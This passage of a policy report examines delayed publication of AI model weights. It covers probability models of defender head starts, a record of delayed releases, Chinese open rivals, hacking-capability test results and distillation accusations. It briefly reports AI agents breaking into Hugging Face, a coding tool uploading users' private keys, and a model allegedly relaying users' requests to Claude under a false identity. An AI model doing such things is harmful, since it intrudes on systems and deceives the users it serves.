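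The assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently fits open-weight models poorly. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, both groups could download it on the same day. After such a release, any difference in access comes from who has the hardware and skill to use the weights. Commey acknowledges that the paper's theoretical model rules out shared events like this.

### The chance of a head start

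Early access to a model protects defenders only once they have found the flaws, repaired them and got the repairs into use. In a defender-first window, they need to finish this before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer publishes its weights.

Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years. The probability density for defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have nothing by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the probability of a head start:

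P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first factor, μ/(μ+λ), is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication.

Commey works an example with slow defenders and fast attackers. Defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the developer waits a year:

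P = 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11.

A longer wait would hardly help, because even an endless one has only a one-in-nine chance of success.

The preprint's illustrative baseline is much kinder to defenders. They need a little under five months on average (μ = 2.5), and attackers need just over a year (λ = 0.95). A half-year window then gives

P = 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−1.725)) = 0.725 × 0.822 ≈ 0.60.

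Attackers find a substitute first in about 23% of cases, and in about 18% neither side has finished when the weights come out. Extending the delay to a year raises defenders' chance of a head start to 70%, but a second year adds only two percentage points.

That baseline may be too optimistic about attackers, since recent open models have matched closed ones on hacking tests in about four to seven months. If attackers simply waited for an open model, the half-year window would succeed 52% of the time with an average wait of seven months, and 43% with an average wait of four. These conversions are rough because, as Commey warns, the lag between two models' release dates isn't the time an attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute. Some attackers will also have quicker routes than waiting for a download.

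P also describes only one representative deployment. A window could protect a large software company but leave every hospital that never received the model unprotected.

### The simulation

The full model adds the general benefits of access, opportunistic misuse, the losses from delay, and a one-time penalty for releasing something that nobody can recall, all measured on a single welfare scale. With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.067, just ahead of immediate safeguarded release at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459, and minimally restricted weights score −1.955.

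The 1.72-year optimum shouldn't be read as a recommendation. Commey allowed delays of at most two years and cautions against relying on an optimum so close to that limit. It also scores only slightly better than publishing immediately. A one-year delay gives a 70% chance of a head start, and extending it to 1.72 years raises that chance only to 72%. The extra months probably improve the score mainly by postponing the assumed downsides of publication.

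To see how much the answer depends on the inputs, Commey varied 13 of them together, testing 2,048 combinations spread across chosen ranges. The exercise was then repeated with wider ranges. (The window's share in the wider ranges is what remains after the other three.)

| Policy | Best in main ranges | Best in wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
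| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time. Its share quadruples between the narrowest and widest ranges, without any new evidence about the world. The 43.6% is the share of combinations that safeguarded release won among those Commey chose to test, not the probability that safeguarded release is right.

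The conditions under which each option wins are more informative than the totals. With the other inputs at their baseline values, minimally restricted release wins when opportunistic misuse is very low, because safeguards have little to prevent. Safeguarded release wins when misuse is moderate, and the defender-first window wins when it is higher. Controlled access wins when misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes.

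The assumed benefits of wider access affected the preprint's results more than the speed of substitution, its main subject. When attackers' speed relative to defenders' was in the slowest quarter of its range, controlled access won 25.3% of the combinations, compared with 12.9% in the fastest quarter. Its share fell further, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the assumed benefits of wider access grew. Two people could therefore agree about how fast attackers find substitutes and still disagree about publishing, because one of them values privacy, competition and local control more.

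Many results were also close. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01 on the welfare scale. When attackers were more than about twice as fast as defenders, the best window at some levels of misuse was either a few days or almost two years, and both beat immediate safeguarded release by less than 0.01.

### Deadlines and the speed of repair

In Commey's formula, the defenders' speed is fixed, but a deadline can change how quickly people work. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that learns of a software flaw and decides how long to keep it secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. They argue that the length of this period affects both how quickly the maker produces the patch and how good it is.

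*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best deadline in that model falls between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy. It gives the vendor enough time to write the patch, but not so much that the vendor puts it off. The software industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension.

A similar effect could make a long release delay less protective than a short one. In the baseline case, a half-year window has a 60% chance of success. If the developer instead announces a full year and defenders respond by working half as fast, μ falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and the chance of success drops to 51%.

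How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Marks based his release protocol on this kind of disclosure. A vendor with one flaw knows what it has to repair, but a model that is good at hacking may expose flaws in the systems of thousands of organisations, many of which won't know they have a deadline. An announced publication date might push a browser maker to act but make no difference to a small water company.

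A later game adds a hacker, and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, by Canann, finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. A hacker who could easily have found the flaw anyway gains less from the announcement. AI is making such searches much easier.

### Giving defenders the model first

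Landolt and colleagues start from that result but have the AI developer, rather than the software vendor, decide the timing. In their game, the developer can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks early, or withhold it from both sides. Attackers and defenders then race over the same software flaws. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the model it has.

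Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack, while a defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine weeks to install. Attackers can also study the shipped patch to learn what it repairs.

The table gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw, calculated from the success rates that Landolt and colleagues estimated for two Anthropic models. It leaves out both sides' tactics and any attacks based on the patch.

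| Who has which model | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the stronger model speeds up the patch by three weeks but speeds up the attack by more than four. Defenders finish ahead only when they alone have the new model. In the full game, too, defenders' welfare depends mainly on the difference between the two sides' models and much less on how capable both are.

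When the two sides in the game competed over two flaws, the best head start for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. It reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under simultaneous release. For a single flaw, the best head start was about half as long. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates at random for four successive model upgrades, and some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials for each upgrade.

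The 168-day figure is no firmer than Commey's 1.72 years. The success rates came from GPT-5.1, which played five different security experts and converted published test results into weekly chances. Landolt and colleagues didn't base the cost of delay on data. They tried a range of costs and used one for which an intermediate window was best. They present the result as support for a strategy rather than a precise duration.

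Their game also has no rival developers, so attackers stay a generation behind until the developer lets them catch up, whereas Commey assumes they can find a substitute at any time. If an open model reached the same hacking ability after four months, the last six or seven weeks of a 168-day head start would lose much of their value.

The game also does not distinguish hosted access from open weights. In the game, a model is public once attackers can use it, so the recommended head start comes before general availability. If a developer sells hosted access to everyone and publishes the weights six months later, attackers have part of the model's help from the beginning, and the delay withholds only the help that the safeguards block.

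The result does give some support to publishing weights a generation behind. Defenders keep an advantage if they are already using a stronger successor when attackers download the old weights. It isn't enough for the developer to have launched that successor.

### What nobody has measured

All the welfare values in Commey's simulation are assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured:

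- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defender take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long it takes to get from having a model to having a tested defence in use;
- how many attackers could act only because of a public release, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection comes from giving more people access, and whether a gain in capability goes further in attack or in defence;
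- how often hosted models block legitimate security work (as they did when Hugging Face investigated a break-in), how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Measuring the open-closed gap more precisely wouldn't provide most of these. Commey wants developers to estimate them for each group before claiming that a delay gives defenders time. Commey also wants any defender-first window tied to milestones such as tested patches and the share of important software covered.

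Researchers have begun to collect evidence on the third quantity. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large American organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported to them.

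The effect on attacks is less clear. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from a starting level of 1.4%. But Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. If disclosures double and the same number of flaws come under attack, the share halves. The study is therefore good evidence that defenders found many flaws before attackers did and that announcing them didn't cause a surge in attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer.

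Early access for some defenders also affected people who didn't get it. Companies pay many independent researchers to find flaws in their software. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the selected organisations' software reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies outside the programme.

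Mosk couldn't observe whether users installed the patches, so the study covers only part of the time between receiving a model and being protected. The organisations he studied also include Microsoft, Google and Apple, which have large security teams and can send updates to millions of devices. Their speed is a poor guide to how long a release delay must be to protect a hospital running old equipment.

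## Which developers have published weights late, and did they keep their promises?

Developers have published the weights of nine of the ten models in this table, after waiting between 11 days and about a year. The weights of the tenth, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, were five months overdue in late July 2026.

| Model | First public use | Promise | Weights published | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
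| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Announced 14 February 2019 | August 2019: "in a few months" | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | MIT, permissive |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | November 2023 | March 2024: within a week | 17 March 2024 | About 4½ months | Apache 2.0, permissive |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | 8 May 2024 | May 2024: within six months | 11 November 2024 | 187 days | Academic use, on request |
| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | August 2024, as Grok 2 | February 2025: once Grok 3 is stable | 23 August 2025 | About a year | Restricted |
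| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | August 2025: in about six months | Not by late July 2026 | Over 17 months | None yet |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 16 March 2025 | February 2025: from 30 June | 30 June 2025 | 106 days | Apache 2.0, permissive |
| AlphaGenome (Google DeepMind) | 25 June 2025 | June 2025: at a later date | 28 January 2026 | 217 days | Non-commercial |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | July 2026: by 27 July | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Separate deal for large sellers |
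| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 5 August 2026 | 10 August 2026: in a few weeks | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | Separate deal for large sellers |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | 6 October 2026 | October 2026: by the end of the month | 29 October 2026 | 23 days | Allows self-hosting and customising |

GPT-2's delay runs from its announcement, because OpenAI never hosted the model for the public. The table leaves out separate open models such as gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse Glimmer.

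### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that one of the main worries was that people would use the model to generate fake news.

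MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought OpenAI's delayed release was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI described the delay as an experiment in how to handle high-stakes research.

At first, OpenAI didn't promise to publish the full model. In May, three months after the announcement, it adopted a "staged release" plan and published a version with 355 million weights. A version with 774 million followed on 20 August. OpenAI then said it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change this. This was an early evidence-based trigger, with publication as the default, but OpenAI didn't specify how much misuse would stop the release.

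Other people were building copies in the meantime. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his own version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published theirs on 22 August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

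For the last 75 of the 264 days, anyone could download a model of the same size and similar quality from someone else, so the delay no longer kept the capability scarce. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger language models had also come out since August, but said it had continued with its plan so that other developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

OpenAI published five findings with the full model:

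- People found its writing convincing. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, they gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The 774-million version scored 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07.
- Extremists could fine-tune it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions to produce propaganda for four ideologies.
- Detection was hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too unreliable to use without other checks.
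- There was no strong evidence of misuse so far.
- Researchers needed better standards for studying bias in such models.

OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already out. But that version was itself more convincing than the one from May, which the full model outscored by 0.84 points.

The stages gave OpenAI useful evidence. Outsiders tested the smaller versions, and partner universities studied the larger ones privately, before the company published the full model, which it could not undo. Publishing the full model also had a defensive purpose, since people could use it to build better detectors.

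OpenAI didn't make this its normal practice. It offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an API in 2020, and didn't publish another language model's weights until it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

### xAI and the older Groks

xAI has come closest to having a standing rule. When the company launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that its general approach was to open the last version once the next one was fully out. xAI would therefore open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was running stably, which it expected within a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. This is a successor trigger with an extra condition, and xAI decides when the new model counts as stable.

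xAI's first release didn't follow that rule. The company launched its Grok chatbot in November 2023 and published the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. TechBriefly (2026) gives this as an example of xAI opening a previous-generation model, but xAI didn't announce the successor, Grok-1.5, until eleven days later. Engadget points out that xAI published the raw base model, which it hadn't fine-tuned for any specific task. The public therefore didn't get the chatbot that subscribers had been using.

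Musk probably published Grok-1 partly for publicity. He had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, partly for keeping its models closed, and the release let him draw a contrast with the company.

Grok 2 took longer than promised. Musk announced on 23 August 2025 that xAI had opened Grok 2.5, which he called the company's best model of the previous year. That was six months after the promise, and the model was two generations old because xAI had launched Grok 4 in July. Its licence was more restrictive than Grok-1's. Asianet Newsable reported that it allowed only research and non-commercial use, and Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quoted an engineer who found "some anti-competitive terms" in it.

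The terms suggest that xAI wanted developers to try the model but didn't want to help its rivals. Musk's announcement gave no safety reason for the wait. The release probably added little risk, because several Chinese open models were already ahead of it. These included Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*.

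In the same post, Musk wrote that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, which implied a release around 23 February 2026. Alomar (2025) reported the promise the next day in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*. Engadget advised readers to be skeptical of the date, given Musk's record on timelines.

Shortly before the deadline, on 8 February, somebody asked Musk on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 open, and he answered "Yes". This only repeated the pledge, although TechBriefly described it as fulfilling it. The weights still weren't out in late July, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, which summarises a Reddit discussion. A forum summary is a weak source, but users could easily check this claim because anyone could download published weights.

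Grok 3 was also overdue under Musk's general rule. xAI had launched Grok 4 a year earlier and Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Musk's one-word answer in February gave no new date, and the reason for the delay is unclear. One guess is that xAI doesn't want to help competitors copy newer models that build on Grok 3.

xAI did open something else that July, which is easy to confuse with a model release. Users had discovered that Grok Build, its programming tool, could upload the entire folder they ran it in to xAI's cloud storage. One user said it had taken his password database and private keys, according to Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Musk promised to delete the data, and the company published the tool's code. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) reports that xAI was responding mainly to these privacy concerns. People can now inspect the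 program that runs on their computers, but publishing its code doesn't give them the weights of Grok 4.5, the model behind it.

### Three releases with a date set in advance

Baidu, the Chinese search company, provides the clearest example of a fixed delay. In February 2025, before launching ERNIE 4.5, it said it would publish the model's weights from 30 June. It began hosting the model on 16 March and published the weights of ten versions on the promised day.

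Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models. He told investors in February that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that publishes its weights, had shown how much openness helps a model spread. This explains why Baidu opened the model, but it may have waited three and a half months so that it could charge for the model while it was new.

Moonshot AI also released its weights on the date it had promised. Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) reports that the company published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he wants to win users by being more open than the American companies, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026).

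Moonshot probably waited 11 days for engineering and publicity reasons. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company published the weights with a technical report, code for running the model efficiently, and tools for running AI agents at scale. Such material takes time to prepare. The launch had already drawn attention by causing a sell-off in AI shares, and the release of the weights drew attention again within two weeks.

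Mistral AI combined engineering with some safety testing. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, which it nicknamed "le Chonk", and promised on its website to release the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the date as 27 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights came out on 29 October. This was two days later than the date Cybernews gave, but within Mistral's own deadline.

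During the wait, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version of the model with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. These groups looked for weaknesses and dangers in realistic conditions, which ordinary customers of the moderated preview couldn't easily do. This resembles Commey's defender-first window, but it lasted only 23 days, and anyone could use the moderated version from the start. That is enough time to find some problems in the model, but not for hospitals or software companies to fix many of the flaws it might find in their systems.

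Mistral also kept training the model after the preview. It says three more weeks of training raised the model's score on a test of using a computer's command line from 28% to 41%. The released model was therefore considerably more capable than the preview. This helps programmers, but it makes the preview a less reliable guide to the risks of the released weights. Partners who tested the model in the first week, for instance, hadn't tested the skills it gained later.

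When Mistral measured refusals again, the final model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, up from about 95% for the preview. That figure doesn't cover retrained copies. Mistral's release post also presents much of its partners' testing as evidence of how well the model finds and repairs flaws. It quotes Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, praising the model's performance and cost.

Mistral's reason for opening the model is mostly commercial. It argues that hosted models can refuse legitimate security work, and that losing access to one during an attack is itself a danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is selling the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

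### Meta's few weeks

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it the company's first model without open weights. Four months later, Meta partly resumed publishing weights.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model on 5 August (Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). On 10 August it promised to open the weights "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica put it in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In September Meta released version 1.3 and said it hadn't decided whether to open that one, but still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 (The Next Web, *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta kept its promise on 1.2, but released the weights 66 days after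 making it, which is longer than "the next few weeks" suggests.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) confirms that the company gave the model extra safety training because it was opening the weights. Meta also tested the model against its own framework for severe risks and found that it met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in the model card (a document that describes a model and its tests), but said the full evaluation report would come later. Outsiders would therefore get the complete evidence only after the weights were public, when their objections could no longer prevent the release.

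Meta called the downloadable model Muse Spark Open, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced it under the old name, which caused minor confusion.

The pledge also served Meta's politics and business. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay criticising American "restrictions" that he said helped foreign laboratories, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interprets the open models as a way for Meta to reach people through hardware it doesn't control. Meta also announced a new independent board structure for overseeing model releases, so it may later have to satisfy people other than its own staff before it publishes.

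Meta could have kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed if it had wanted only to protect sales, or released the weights in August if it had wanted only publicity. The extra safety training explains some of the wait, but outsiders can't tell how much, because Meta was also preparing the model to run on different makers' chips and on Apple desktop computers.

### Scientific models

Google DeepMind has twice published the weights of a scientific model about six months after launching it. One was AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind described it in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024 and let scientists use it on a website, but limited their daily use and which molecules they could study.

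Many scientists objected that they couldn't check or build on the work without the code. Within days, DeepMind said it would release the code and weights for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November. Researchers have to apply for the weights, so this was closer to vetted access than to open publication.

DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts before the launch, but it gave a commercial reason for limiting access. It wanted scientists to benefit without weakening the drug business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. By the time the weights came out, several groups, including Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery, had released similar models. As with GPT-2, the wait had given others a reason to build their own version.

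AlphaGenome predicts how small changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. DeepMind offered it through an API for non-commercial research on 25 June 2025, and said it planned to release the model later, but gave no date. The weights followed on 28 January 2026, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The timing suggests that DeepMind was following the common academic practice of publishing code and data with the final paper.

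These two cases show that a delay can also work for models that lack a chatbot's conversational safeguards. A scientific model usually has no refusals for a user to remove, so the main controls on its hosted version are limits on who uses it, how often and for what. Publishing the weights without vetting would remove all these limits.

### Reading the record

The two developers that named a specific day in their own announcements, Baidu and Moonshot, both kept to it. Looser promises tended to run late. xAI said it would publish Grok 2's weights within a few months and took six, and the wait for Grok 3, promised in "about six months", had reached eleven months by late July 2026. But these are only a few cases, and the companies also differed in size, country and motive. A precise date may simply mean that a company has already decided to publish and done most of the work.

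The table probably makes developers look more reliable than they are. Grok 3 is in it because Musk made a public promise that people remembered. If another company privately planned to publish a model's weights and then dropped the idea, outsiders wouldn't know. A promise made a few days before a release, such as the one for Grok-1, is also much easier to keep than a promise to publish a leading model in a year's time.

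No developer has compared a late release with an early one, so the record doesn't show whether waiting prevented harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence that people had misused GPT-2, but that could mean that the staged release worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that OpenAI couldn't see most of the misuse. If a model of that size had been as dangerous as people feared in February, there should have been some sign of it in the 75 days when anyone could download the copy from Brown. There was no obvious wave of machine-written propaganda or fraud, which is slight evidence that the delay wasn't what kept people safe. Because GPT-2 was much weaker than today's models, this gives little reason to expect the same result again.

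A better test would compare two similar models, one whose developer published the weights at launch and one whose developer waited six months. Researchers would measure the harm done with each over the same length of time after publication. Even this would be difficult, because attackers can run either model on their own computers, where nobody tracks how they use it.

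## What does one developer's delay achieve when rivals publish at once?

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October 2026, people had already been able to download Kimi K3 for 80 days. Kimi K3 scored higher on coding, so Meta's 71-day wait had kept little coding ability from anyone. If rivals publish comparable models first, a developer's delay keeps the capability from few people, and customers who want their own copy of a model may already have chosen a rival's.

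### The substitutes of 2026

Chinese developers published strong models throughout 2026. The table shows the main releases after GLM-5, which Z.AI published in February. Lambert gives the months of the GLM releases and most of the licence terms.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | June | MIT, permissive |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | By July | MIT, permissive |
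| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July | Separate deal for large sellers |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | August | Security review above $10 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November | Separate deal for large sellers |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro much as it had released K3. It began hosting the model on 23 October, promised the weights and published them 12 days later, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on command-line tasks in Moonshot's own tests.

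Suppose Anthropic had promised in February 2026 to publish Claude Opus 4.6 after a year. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, so attackers would have had a substitute for that kind of work during the last eight months of the delay. Customers who wanted to run a model themselves could also have used GLM-5.2, so they would have had little reason to wait for Anthropic.

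A delay withholds a model from defenders as well as attackers, but it makes less difference to both once a rival has released a good substitute. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts that Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, running on its own servers.

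### Did waiting drive users away?

Chinese open models have gained many users, but the available figures measure different things. The first three rows come from reports summarised by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, and the last comes from Mozilla. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies.

| Measure | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
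| Hugging Face downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% Chinese open models, 36.5% American | Downloads aren't users, and the period ends before GLM-5.2 and K3 |
| Derivative models on Hugging Face | 151,448 based on Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total | Some derivatives may have hardly any users |
| OpenRouter tokens, April 2026 | Over 45% went to Chinese developers | Covers one service only |
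| OpenRouter requests, August 2026 | DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks | Covers one service only |

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because one company's servers can download the same file many times and a single download can serve thousands of people. OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they probably react to prices more than most users do.

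A company can lose share without losing users. On OpenRouter, requests to DeepSeek's models grew 12.6-fold in the year to August 2026, while requests to Google's tripled. In Mozilla's developer survey, half of those who used AI models used both open and closed ones. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had given up on open models tended to blame the work of running them more than their cost.

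None of this shows that American delays led users to switch to Chinese models, because the two countries' models differ in price, licence and timing. The Manhattan Institute blames the unpredictability of American open releases, but also says that Chinese models win largely on price. It reports that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion weights carry one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

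Price explains the use of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter better than open weights do. OpenRouter's customers send requests to servers run by other companies, so they could use the models even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. Publication still affects what they pay, because any company can host an open model and compete on price. A late release would postpone that competition. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, so its traffic since then should show how many users had come for the low price.

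Timing probably matters more to a hospital that needs to run a model on its own machines. If American developers offer nothing suitable when it needs one, the hospital must use a foreign model or go without. To measure how many such users a developer loses by delaying, researchers would need to compare models of similar ability, price and licence that were released after different waits.

### What a leading developer still withholds

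The best closed models can do things that no open rival has matched, especially in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how far Kimi K3 trailed leading American models just before Moonshot published the model's weights, both at exploiting 41 browser flaws and at a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
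|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results are a good guide to what attackers would gain from those models' weights. With the weights of a leading American model, an attacker could have taken control through about half of the 41 flaws, compared with none using K3. Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore have withheld a lot of capability from attackers in July by keeping its best model private, whatever Moonshot did.

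The margin doesn't guarantee safety. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. An attacker who can retry easily may need only one success. K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas users of the American models normally face safeguards that block such requests.

Publishing a model can help attackers even if an open rival scores the same. Suppose attackers can break into 30 of 100 hospital networks using K3, and could also break into 30 using a withheld model, but only 20 networks are on both lists. Publishing the withheld model would raise the attackers' total from 30 to 40. The benefit of withholding shrinks as more rivals publish, because a sixth model is likely to expose fewer additional networks than a second.

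A rival's open model is also a poor substitute for the delayed one if an attacker can't run it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, so it needs very powerful hardware. But anyone with suitable servers can host an open model and rent out access, and the supply of such servers is growing. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for the model on two of its systems.

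### Are the rivals copying the withheld models?

A rival's open model may have gained some of its ability from the closed model it competes with, through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. The American government and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of doing it covertly and on a large scale with other companies' models.

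Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, against three Chinese laboratories. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said they had reached Claude through resellers' proxy services, one of which ran tens of thousands of accounts at once. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot.

On 22 July, six days after K3 launched, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before.

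*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers criticised Kratsios for publishing no evidence with the claim. The timing also raises some doubt, because Claude Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, which is probably too short a time to train a model that large from scratch. It could have been long enough to train a nearly finished model further on Fable's answers.

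*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Moonshot hadn't responded publicly by 23 July. Moonshot later denied the accusations, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a CNN report.

In September Anthropic went further, alleging that Moonshot had secretly passed Kimi users' requests to Claude, shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept the data for training. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama* reports that this allegedly involved about 300,000 requests and 5,380 fake accounts in ten days. Anthropic also named DeepSeek and the developers of Qwen and GLM, among others. Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't immediately reply to requests for comment. Three American agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct that week, and the Chinese government rejected the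 claims.

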